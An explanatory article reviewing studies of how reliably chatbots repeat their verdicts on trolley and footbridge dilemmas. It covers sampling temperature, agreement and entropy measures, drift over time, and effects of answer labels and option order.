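# Test-retest reliability of chatbot verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas

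## Sacrificial dilemmas, chatbot answers and the meaning of reliability

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a respondent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Psychologists check it when they want to treat a person's answers as measurements. Researchers now also ask chatbots moral questions, often sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can kill one person, or let one person die, to save a larger number.

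Chatbots do not always give the same answer when asked about the same dilemma again. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent the same request 1,000 times to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. They asked whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time. The other 27.8% were non-answers, mostly remarks on how hard the choice is, with a few flat refusals. Asking only once would not have revealed this variation.

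The reliability of these verdicts matters to users and researchers. Users may take a reply as advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), who got contradictory advice from ChatGPT in December 2022, hold that a reliable adviser must give the same advice on the same issue. Researchers take the replies as evidence about the model, for instance that it is "utilitarian" or that its successor is more so. Reliability is separate from correctness, since a chatbot could give the same wrong verdict every time.

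### The switch case and the footbridge case

The trolley problem began as a side example in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would exchange one life for five, but Foot expected readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and to recoil from framing the innocent man. She argued that the driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one man to aid others, and she held that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid.

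In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), the philosopher who gave the problem its name, replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch beside the track. The bystander kills nobody by doing nothing, so Foot's explanation would forbid throwing the switch, but Thomson thought the bystander may throw it. This is the modern switch case. In the older footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large person off a bridge into its path. Lillehammer, in a later essay collection also titled *The Trolley Problem*, traces the footbridge case to a paper Thomson published in 1976.

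Thomson distinguished such cases by imagining that the one person vanishes just before anybody acts. In the switch case, the five still live because the trolley still turns. In the footbridge case, they die because the plan needs a body on the track. Pushing the victim also takes physical force against them, unlike pulling the lever.

The usual summary, that most people accept the switch and most reject the push, is better supported for the switch. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) gathered answers from 70,000 visitors to a popular website. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push. The visitors were self-selected, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men, so the 51% cannot be generalized to humanity at large. In every country, the switch had more support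 than the push.

### Utilitarian and deontological answers

Consequentialist theories judge a choice by the state of affairs it brings about. Utilitarianism, the best-known of them, identifies the good with welfare, understood for example as happiness or the satisfaction of desires. Its conventional form adds up everyone's welfare, so five lives outweigh one in both trolley cases if nothing else is at stake. Deontological theories judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. In their familiar forms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden however good their effects. On this view, a norm against killing the innocent rules out the push even if it would save the five.

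Psychologists use the two theories to score people's answers. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes the convention, in which a yes to the lever or the push counts as utilitarian because it maximises well-being for the larger number, and a no counts as deontological because it respects the norm against killing. This makes a one-word answer easy to score. The psychologist Joshua Greene linked utilitarian judgments to cool deliberation and deontological ones to emotion, which led Pfeffer and colleagues to wonder whether a model built to reason at length before answering would lean utilitarian. The reasoning model they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered yes to the lever in 99.2% of 1,000 requests.

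The key is coarse, though. Many deontologists permit turning the trolley because the agent only redirects an existing threat. A yes in the switch case therefore fits both theories, and it is mainly the footbridge case that separates them. Even there, as Gawronski and Ng point out, a person may say yes out of concern for the five or out of indifference to harming the one. People high in psychopathy say yes more often, which is unlikely to reflect greater benevolence. A no may reflect respect for a norm or just a preference for doing nothing.

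### How a chatbot produces a verdict

A chatbot uses a large language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature, written T, controls how much the draw favours the front-runner:

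probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

At T = 1 the software uses the scores unchanged. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between them, and as T approaches zero the software, in principle, always picks the highest-scoring token. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026), a replication of the experiment by Pfeffer and colleagues, reports that the default for OpenAI's models is 1.0. Both studies used the default.

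GPT-4o's answers on the switch case show how much the temperature setting matters. Leaving out non-answers, the odds of yes against no are 41.5 to 30.7, or 1.35 to 1, so yes is the verdict in 57% of the remaining replies. If we assume for simplicity that a single token determines the verdict, halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the share of yes to 65%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 95%, though the model's scores stay the same. A chatbot running at low temperature can therefore seem firmly committed to yes when yes is only slightly ahead of no.

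Real replies contain more than one token, and the software samples each one. An early "I'm sorry" can make the rest of the reply more likely to be a non-answer. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before the reply, and the software samples every token of that too.

The model computes each token from the text of the current conversation, including earlier messages, but a new conversation starts without them. Some consumer chatbots store notes about a user between conversations, which researchers can avoid by sending separate requests through the programming interface, as Pfeffer and colleagues did. A person who takes the same test twice may recall the first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which a chatbot cannot do in a new conversation without such notes.

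A chatbot's yes or no is therefore one draw from a distribution. A single yes from GPT-4o on the switch case shows very little more than that yes is a possible verdict. Researchers have to send the question many times to learn how likely each verdict is.

### Reliability, validity and the single respondent

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 80 kilograms every time the same person steps on it is reliable. But if that person took the number as a measure of physical fitness, it would have poor validity, even if the weight were correct.

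The label "utilitarian" can lead to the same mistake. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that sacrificial dilemmas reveal attitudes to harming one person for the sake of several, but do not measure what they regard as the core of utilitarianism, an impartial concern for everybody's well-being. Himmelreich applies the point to chatbots, arguing that the label may overstate what a yes measures. This objection would stand even if a model answered yes every time.

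Unreliability is a problem in itself, because a verdict that may reverse the next time the chatbot is asked is weak evidence of any lasting disposition. Asking many times and counting the replies reduces that problem but does not correct a wrong label.

For people, psychologists usually report reliability as a correlation. They give a group the same test twice and check whether those who scored high the first time score high again. Gawronski and Ng, for example, cite correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 over one month for two scores drawn from a battery of dilemmas. The correlation describes how consistently the test orders people. If everyone's score rose by the same amount between sessions, it would be 1 even though no one had repeated their score. It would be undefined if everyone had the same score in both sessions, despite complete agreement, because there would be no differences between people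 to correlate.

A single model asked a single question is in a similar position, because there are no other respondents to rank it against. Pfeffer and colleagues remark that GPT-4o's spread of answers on the switch case resembles the results of surveys with humans. But the spread in a survey comes from differences between people, each of whom may answer quite consistently, whereas GPT-4o's comes from variation in one respondent's answers. A thousand replies give a good estimate of how likely that respondent is to give each answer, but they are still replies from one respondent. Himmelreich lists the dependence between replies from one model among the limits of such studies.

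One measure of a single model's reliability is pairwise agreement, the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt give the same verdict. It equals the sum of the squared shares of the possible verdicts. For GPT-4o on the switch case, counting non-answers as a third verdict, that is 0.415² + 0.307² + 0.278², or about 34%. On the footbridge case, the same model answered no 89% of the time and never yes, so its agreement was 80%. The reasoning model o1-mini showed the reverse pattern, with 98% agreement on the switch case and only 36% on the footbridge case, where it split between yes, no and refusal. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular question.

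Alternatively, a researcher can measure stability across items by giving the model a whole battery of dilemmas twice, then counting how many verdicts stay the same or correlating the two sets of scores. Existing large sets of dilemmas could be used for this; *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) used more than 600 distinct trolley problems. The correlation indicates whether the model ranks the dilemmas in the same order both times. The human coefficient concerns the ranking of people, so a value of 0.8 on one measure is not comparable to 0.8 on the other.

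### Four ways of asking again

Experiments on chatbots differ in what they hold fixed when they repeat "the same question". Resampling means sending the identical prompt again in a fresh conversation, which holds fixed everything the researcher controls. If the verdict changes, the cause is the random draw or, when days have passed, possibly a change in the provider's systems. The rate of disagreement under resampling is the noise floor for every other comparison. For GPT-4o on the switch case it is about 66%, the complement of the 34% agreement above. An experimenter who repeatedly compared one reply to each of two wordings would therefore see different verdicts in about 66% of the pairs even if the wording had no effect.

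Other experiments change the answer format but keep the dilemma the same. Himmelreich replaced the instruction to answer "Yes or No" with "No or Yes". That order is irrelevant under any moral theory, so if reversing it shifts the verdicts by more than the noise floor, part of what looked like a moral judgment was a response to the layout of the question. Forcing a choice also changes the format. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT by then recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice, so a prompt that allows only yes or no may produce a verdict that the chatbot would not otherwise have given.

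Rewording is harder to interpret, because two questions that look equivalent may differ in meaning. New names for the people on the track should make no difference. But Himmelreich also replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", and the answers to these questions can differ. Thomson reported that everybody she asked thought the driver may turn the trolley, while only some thought the driver must. Someone who thinks the driver may turn it but doesn't have to could answer yes to the second wording and hesitate over the first without contradiction. A changed verdict therefore counts as unreliability only to the extent that the two wordings mean the same thing.

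Earlier messages in the conversation can also alter the verdict, sometimes for good reason. If the user has just mentioned that the side track is empty, the answer ought to change. A good argument might also justify a change, as it might for a person, but earlier messages about recipes would not. Krügel and colleagues removed this source of variation by resetting ChatGPT before each prompt, but they also varied the wording between prompts, so the contradictory advice they collected may reflect the wording, the random draw or both. Wording cannot explain any variation across the 1,000 identical requests to GPT-4o.

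## Repeating the identical question, minutes or days apart

### One thousand requests for each dilemma

Pfeffer and colleagues tested both trolley cases on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (6 August 2024 version) and the reasoning model o1-mini (12 September 2024 version). They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times, for a total of 4,000 replies, including GPT-4o's 1,000 on the switch case.

The switch prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then asked for only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form but asked about pushing the person off the bridge. The researchers wanted short answers that needed no interpretation, and they asked for the death count to catch replies based on a misreading of the case. Neither prompt described the tracks or the bridge, so the model had to supply those details from its training.

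Many replies broke the yes-or-no rule anyway, and the researchers sorted all of them into four categories. They divided the non-answers into "other", for replies that discussed the dilemma without choosing, and refusals, such as "I'm afraid I cannot help with this." Pfeffer and colleagues think most refusals came from restrictions on violent content.

| Verdict | GPT-4o, switch | GPT-4o, footbridge | o1-mini, switch | o1-mini, footbridge |
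|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Other | 26.1% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that o1-mini uses some of its extra processing to produce more stable answers. That fits the switch case but not the footbridge case, where o1-mini was much less stable than GPT-4o. Himmelreich later found a similar pattern in o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model. With the same switch prompt, 86 of o3's 100 replies were yes. With the footbridge prompt, 55 were refusals, 40 were no and 5 were yes. Reasoning before the reply seems to make the verdict more stable on some dilemmas and less stable on others.

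### Pairwise agreement and entropy

The pairwise agreement of 34% given earlier for GPT-4o on the switch case counts all non-answers as one verdict. Treating "other" and refusals as separate verdicts changes the sum slightly:

0.415² + 0.307² + 0.261² + 0.017² ≈ 0.33

With 1,000 replies the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way.

A researcher could also discard the non-answers and compare only the yes and no replies. The table lists all three methods and the lowest agreement each allows, which occurs when the replies are spread evenly over the categories.

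| Model and case | Four categories | Non-answers pooled | Yes and no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 33% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| o1-mini, switch | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 31% | 36% | 56% |
| Lowest possible | 25% | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4o's agreement on the switch case is 33% with non-answers included and 51% without them, close to the 50% that coin tosses would give with only two possible verdicts. The 51% covers only the 52% of pairs in which both replies were yes or no. For o1-mini on the footbridge case, both replies were yes or no in 35% of pairs.

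The best way to treat refusals and answers that only discuss the difficulty of ethics depends on the purpose. Pooling them makes sense when measuring the chatbot's reliability as an adviser, because neither gives the user any advice. A researcher who wants to know why the model failed to choose needs to keep them separate. Discarding both is reasonable only for measuring how consistent the model is when it does choose.

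A model can show high agreement while mostly refusing to answer. In Himmelreich's data, o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, refused the footbridge prompt 86 times in 100, said no 12 times and said yes twice. That works out at 75% agreement, close to GPT-4o's 80% on the same case. Without the share of each response, these figures would not show that GPT-4o repeated a no while o3-mini mostly repeated a refusal.

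Normalized entropy is an alternative measure, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva used in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). For K categories with shares p₁ to p_K, it is:

normalized entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K

Any category with a share of zero contributes nothing. The result is 0 when every reply falls into one category and 1 when the replies spread evenly over all K, so a high value means low reliability. With Pfeffer and colleagues' four categories, GPT-4o scores 0.83 on the switch case and 0.29 on the footbridge case, while o1-mini scores 0.04 and 0.90.

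Entropy puts the four results in the same order as pairwise agreement but gives more weight to rare verdicts. Refusals, which made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's footbridge replies, add only 0.03 percentage points to the agreement but account for almost a fifth of the entropy. Entropy is therefore better for detecting rare verdicts, while agreement is easier to interpret because it is a probability. Entropy also depends on how many categories the researcher defines. Adding a fifth category that no reply falls into would lower GPT-4o's entropy score on the switch case from 0.83 to 0.71 but leave the agreement at 33%.

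### The same snapshot nine days later

All these figures describe replies that the researchers collected as one set, so they do not show whether the shares stay the same over time. Himmelreich's replication provides a test, because he sent the same prompts to the same model snapshot, GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, at the same default settings.

On 5 March 2026, 30.3% of GPT-4o's 1,000 replies to the switch prompt were yes, compared with 41.5% in the original study. Nine days later, Himmelreich sent the identical prompt another 100 times as the baseline for an experiment on wording, and 14 of the replies were yes. The model name included in each OpenAI response had not changed.

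A standard test for two proportions shows whether chance could explain the drop between the two March sessions. Together they contain 317 yes replies out of 1,100, or 28.8%. If that were the true probability on both days, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.288 × 0.712 × (1/1,000 + 1/100)) = 0.0475

The observed difference is 0.163, so z is 0.163 ÷ 0.0475, or about 3.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons. The second session was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 24 percentage points.

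The test assumes that the replies are independent, which is reasonable as long as nothing else about the system changes during a session. Himmelreich reports that the rates were stable within each session, which supports the assumption. If replies in the same session shared some hidden influence, the true standard error would be larger, but the variance would have to triple before the difference lost significance at the 5% level.

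A bigger limitation is that the test had only two sessions. It shows that GPT-4o behaved differently in them, but not how often such shifts happen or how large they usually are. The model might have changed once between the two dates, or its behaviour might vary from day to day. Several small sessions on different days would have been more informative than a single session of 1,000 requests.

In the 14 March session, GPT-4o said yes 14 times and no 17 times, avoided choosing 48 times and refused 21 times. Non-answers rose from 28% of replies in the original study to 69%. Among the replies that did choose, the share of yes fell from 57% to 45%, but with only 31 such replies in the later session, that difference could easily be chance (z is about 1.4). The model may therefore have become much less likely to choose, while its balance between yes and no hardly changed.

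Pairwise agreement within a session can miss a change in verdicts between sessions. On 14 March it was 32%, almost exactly what it had been in the original study, although the most common verdict had changed from yes to "other". Measuring reliability over time requires comparing replies from different sessions, by multiplying each verdict's share in the first session by its share in the second and adding the products. By this measure, a reply from the original study and one from 14 March would fall into the same category only 24% of the time.

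Himmelreich's preferred explanation is that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model's weights. A snapshot name identifies the weights, so the provider can change a filter without changing the name. Refusals increased from 1.7% in the original study to 13.7% on 5 March and 21% on 14 March. But a stricter filter should also have produced more refusals on the footbridge case, which is the more violent of the two. GPT-4o answered no to the footbridge prompt 89% of the time in the original study and at least 97% of the time on 14 March, so non-answers there became rarer. Differences in how the two studies sorted replies could account for some of this, though Himmelreich tried to match the original categories.

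Other models' answers barely changed between the two March sessions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, answered yes to the switch prompt in 99% of replies on the first date and 100% on the second. On the footbridge case, o3-mini refused 89% of the time on the first date and 86% on the second. The change may have affected only GPT-4o, or a more general change may have had visible effects only where a model's answers were already close to evenly split.

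Himmelreich does not rule out other changes in the serving layer, the software and hardware that run the model and deliver its replies. OpenAI's API returns a code, system_fingerprint, that identifies the configuration behind each response. A different code on 14 March would have been evidence that OpenAI had changed something in between, but not of which component. Himmelreich did not record the code and recommends that future studies record it for every reply.

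Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 has also shifted in this way, as OpenAI's models have. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, compared its answers in June and August 2026. Anthropic states in its documentation that the weights and configuration behind a model name do not change, but that routing, safety classifiers and sampling software may, causing "minor differences" in behaviour. Over those seven weeks, the effect of the order in which the answer options were listed roughly halved. The model's bias between the words yes and no, measured on the same questions, stayed the same to three decimal places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also began to refuse two dilemmas about a vet that it had previously answered.

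The halving is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its exact size is uncertain, and Huang could not identify the cause. Still, the comparison shows that researchers can miss a change in one kind of behaviour if they check only another. A researcher who tracked only the yes-no bias would have concluded that the model was stable.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

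Researchers sometimes set the temperature to 0, which removes the random draw, hoping to get the same reply every time. Replies from commercial services still vary. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this variation to how servers group requests.

The explanation starts with rounding, since computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. A machine that kept three significant digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and store 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition can lose digits, the order of the additions can change the total. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 in the first step, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

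A language model calculates its scores from very long sums. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The arithmetic routines divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can have its numbers added in a different order and get slightly different scores. The number of other users therefore influences the reply, though their text does not.

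Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's output varies because the batch size changes, not because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which is an older explanation. Its engineers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. But when they calculated the first row of a matrix product by itself, in a smaller batch, the result differed from the same row calculated as part of the whole.

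Tiny differences in the scores usually have no effect, because the leading token is well ahead. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they matter when the two highest scores are almost equal, because a change in the last digit can then put the other token first. A one-word answer to a dilemma can change in this way only if "yes" and "no" are nearly tied.

Longer replies give repeated runs more chances to diverge. A reasoning model may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens before its verdict, and a near-tie between candidate tokens at any point can change the text that follows. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small numerical differences carry over from one step to the next until they alter the output. Two runs could first differ in a minor word early in the reasoning and end with opposite verdicts.

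*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the draws repeatable but does not change the rounding. The remedy is routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published such routines, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software packages that run language models have begun to adopt them. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can use these packages, but those who rely on a company's interface have to accept whatever the company runs.

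Rounding is unlikely to explain most of the variation described so far. Pfeffer and colleagues used the default temperature, at which the random draw alone would produce a mixture of verdicts. Rounding also does not readily explain Himmelreich's drop from 30% to 14%, because it shifts scores by tiny amounts in no consistent direction, so most of the effect should cancel out over many replies.

### Repeat counts for newer models

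GPT-4o's behaviour on the switch case is an extreme example. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Fifteen of the scenarios were trolley problems or similar dilemmas, such as killing one patient to provide organs for several. Madur ran each model with its reasoning mode on and off, and asked every question three times in each of the ten configurations.

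The verdict varied across the three replies on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the configuration. Madur also had the models choose the ethical theory behind each answer from a list that included utilitarianism and deontology. That label was less stable, varying on 4 to 22 scenarios, so a model could repeat its verdict but attach a different theory to it.

Three replies will usually reveal variation in a model that is close to evenly divided. If the probability of yes is p and every reply is either yes or no, all three replies agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. GPT-4o said yes to the switch case 57% of the time, leaving out non-answers, so three replies would all agree 27% of the time and show variation the other 73%. Three replies often miss a weaker tendency to vary, because a model that says yes 90% of the time gives three identical verdicts 73% of the time.

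Madur therefore undercounts the scenarios on which the verdict can change. If a model split its verdicts 90 to 10 on 20 of the scenarios and always gave the same verdict on each of the other 80, Madur's method would detect variation in only five or six on average.

The experiment's design also favoured stability. Madur set the temperature to 0 for the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models, which makes even a narrowly preferred verdict recur almost every time. Only the Claude and GPT models ran at their providers' default settings. Every model had to give a binary judgment, which left little room for the non-answers that made up more than a quarter of GPT-4o's replies. Many of the scenarios were also easy for the models, since without reasoning all five gave the same majority verdict on 79 of them. A low count over the whole set is therefore weak evidence of a model's stability on the hardest sacrificial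 dilemmas.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated their questions more often, but they asked about everyday conflicts. They took posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly towards someone, and had four models assign blame using five categories. For 200 of the posts, they collected 15 replies per model at a temperature of 0.4. The average normalized entropy was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

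If 14 of 15 replies agree and one differs, the normalized entropy with five categories is 0.15. DeepSeek V3's average is about what it would be if this happened on every post. GPT-4.1's average is what it would be if this happened on fewer than a third of the posts and the replies to all the others were unanimous. In a separate check with three runs per post, each model's verdicts differed between runs on 4% to 13% of posts.

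Finer answer scales leave more room for variation. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers asked 19 model configurations to rate people's responsibility and similar matters in healthcare cases, on five- or seven-point scales. They repeated every question ten times and recorded how often each model gave its most common answer. The median across models was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question.

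The researchers compare these figures with a chance level of 20% for the five-point scale, which is too low. If a model picked ratings at random, some would come up more often than others by luck, and the most common would make up about 38% of ten replies on average. The observed medians are still well above 38%, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with 20% implies.

Huang provides the best recent evidence on longer intervals. He sent identical forced-choice prompts to three models twice, days or weeks apart, at a temperature of 1. The prompts covered 20 established moral dilemmas, including a lifeboat case and several assisted-dying cases, but neither the switch nor the footbridge case. The last column of the table shows what the agreement would be if every pair with an unreadable answer counted as a disagreement.

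| Model | Interval | Pairs with two readable verdicts | Same verdict | Same verdict, counting unreadable pairs as disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 of 3,680 | 97.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 of 7,360 | 98.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 of 6,518 | 85.6% | 69% |

The last column is a worst case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, consistently refused to answer the two dilemmas about a vet, and refusing the same question twice is a form of agreement. But the column shows again how much a reliability figure can depend on how replies without a clear yes or no are counted.

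Among the readable answers, the two Claude models nearly always repeated their verdicts, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different verdict about one time in seven. Huang ran Luna with its reasoning switched off, so this rate may not apply to its other settings. Luna's changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the average over all dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1. The average can therefore stay nearly the same even when many individual verdicts reverse.

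There seem to be no comparable repeat counts for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The largest published sets of identical repetitions of the switch and footbridge prompts still come from OpenAI models released in 2024 and early 2025.

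## Changing the labels, the order of options or the form of the answer

To count verdicts, a researcher has to decide how the chatbot should answer, for example with yes or no, with a letter, or in prose. Changing only the answer format leaves the case and the agent's options the same, so no moral reason can justify a new verdict. Any change in the verdicts beyond the noise floor is therefore unreliability.

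This definition covers renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", listing them in the opposite order, and asking for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". Reversing the question fits only if one of the two answers must be yes, as with "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay?" The questions "Do you approve of pulling the lever?" and "Do you oppose it?" don't meet this condition, because someone with no view could consistently answer no to both.

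Asking for an explanation before the verdict also changes only the format, because it gives the chatbot no new moral information. But the chatbot then bases its verdict partly on its own explanation, so the new verdict could be better considered than the old one. A change in verdict still shows that the verdict depends on the researcher's choice of format.

Letting the chatbot answer freely changes the options as well as the format, because the chatbot can then decline to choose. A chatbot that says yes when forced to choose but declines when answering freely has not contradicted itself.

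### From "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)"

The largest test of relabelling used dilemmas about self-driving cars. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave four models computer-generated scenarios in which a car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The groups could differ in size, species, age, gender, fitness or social status. Some scenarios also set passengers against pedestrians, or people crossing legally against people crossing on red. The model had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". Only the scenarios with groups of unequal size resemble sacrificial dilemmas.

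Takemoto scored each trait by how much more often each model spared characters with that trait than characters with the opposite one. Most of the models, like most people, appeared to favour humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with one of the four models, Meta's Llama 2 7B, and got almost the same results. They then generated 50,000 new scenarios and gave them to four open models under 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions changed the labels or the order. Others changed the punctuation between parts of the prompt, turned the instruction into a question, asked which case was better "for you", or told the model never to start its reply with "I".

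The table gives the share of choices that differed from those under the original prompt. "Labels swapped" means the scenarios stayed in order but the first was called Case 2. "Scenarios swapped" means the labels stayed in order but the scenarios switched places.

| Model (year of release) | Relabelled (A) and (B) | Labels swapped | Scenarios swapped | Same choice under all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
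| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 53.2% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 38.3% | 10.0% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 36.4% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 19.8% | 36.7% | 19.3% | 12.6% |

Relabelling changed close to 50% of Llama 2 7B's choices, about the rate expected from random guessing. However, with lettered labels the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so it was not guessing at random.

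Mistral 7B's results are also systematic. Oh and Demberg attribute them to a preference for a particular label, but a preference for a position in the list fits better. Mistral 7B mostly kept its choice when only the labels moved and changed it when the scenarios moved, as a model choosing by position would. A model choosing by label would have changed its choice in both swaps.

The researchers also ran a control in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Averaged over the prompts, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with numbered cases and 94% with lettered ones. Llama 2 7B scored 90% with numbers but 51% with letters, where chance is 50%. Many of Llama 2 7B's changes therefore reflect trouble with lettered answers in general, while Llama 3.1 70B could usually handle them.

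Oh and Demberg conclude that even the larger model cannot reason morally about dilemmas, but their breakdown by trait supports a weaker conclusion. For scenarios that differed in only one trait, they counted a flip unless the model made the same choice in the original prompt, a changed version and the lettered form of that version. Random guessing would fail this test 75% of the time. When the groups differed only in gender, Llama 3.1 70B failed it 70% of the time on average. But a respondent with no preference between saving men and saving women has no reason to choose the same way each time they are forced to choose.

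The scenarios that differed only in the number of people are more relevant to sacrificial dilemmas. On these, Llama 3.1 70B flipped its choice about 10% of the time when the punctuation changed and 16% when the scenarios traded places. Swapping the labels made it flip 73% of the time, perhaps because a list that starts with Case 2 or (B) is unusual. In the control, putting (B) before (A) cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 79%. The model seems to have had a fairly steady preference for saving more people, but an unusual layout could override it.

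Oh and Demberg did not report how often the models changed their choices when given the identical prompt again. They used a temperature of 0.6, so some of the 19.8% for Llama 3.1 70B is probably resampling noise, but their figures do not show how much. The models are also old, and three of the four are small.

### How a preference for a label looked like a moral preference

Another problem with the original scenarios was that Takemoto's program had not distributed the traits evenly between the two labels. When the groups differed in size, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller one in 2,086.

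Suppose a model ignores the content and chooses Case 1 with probability q. It spares the larger group with probability 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) and the smaller group the rest of the time. The difference between the two probabilities is:

apparent preference for the larger group = q − 0.5

A model that always chose Case 1 would seem to favour larger groups by 50 percentage points, and always choosing Case 2 would produce an equal apparent preference for smaller groups. This explains why nearly all of Llama 2 7B's apparent moral preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg changed the labels to letters and the model began to choose (B).

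The imbalance explains less of the original result. With the labels Case 1 and Case 2, Llama 2 7B chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid replies, which would create an apparent preference of only three percentage points. Any larger preference must have had another cause, unless the model chose Case 1 much more often in some scenarios than in others.

In about 24,800 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, passengers always had one label and pedestrians the other, so a preference for the label and a preference for the group would have looked identical.

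The new set of scenarios divided the traits evenly between the two cases. The OLMo models, which chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time, now had scores near zero on many traits. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several traits, though many of these differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. Balancing the options removes a false preference from the average, but it does not make single verdicts reliable, because an OLMo model would still usually choose whichever group came second.

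### The bias towards "no" and towards inaction

The words "yes" and "no" are also labels, and a model can be biased towards one of them. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They found that the models were biased towards answering "no" and had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did.

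Dolan (2025) describes the four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the second, the models and 474 new participants answered logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from the forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew on. In the fourth, the researchers looked for the source of the biases.

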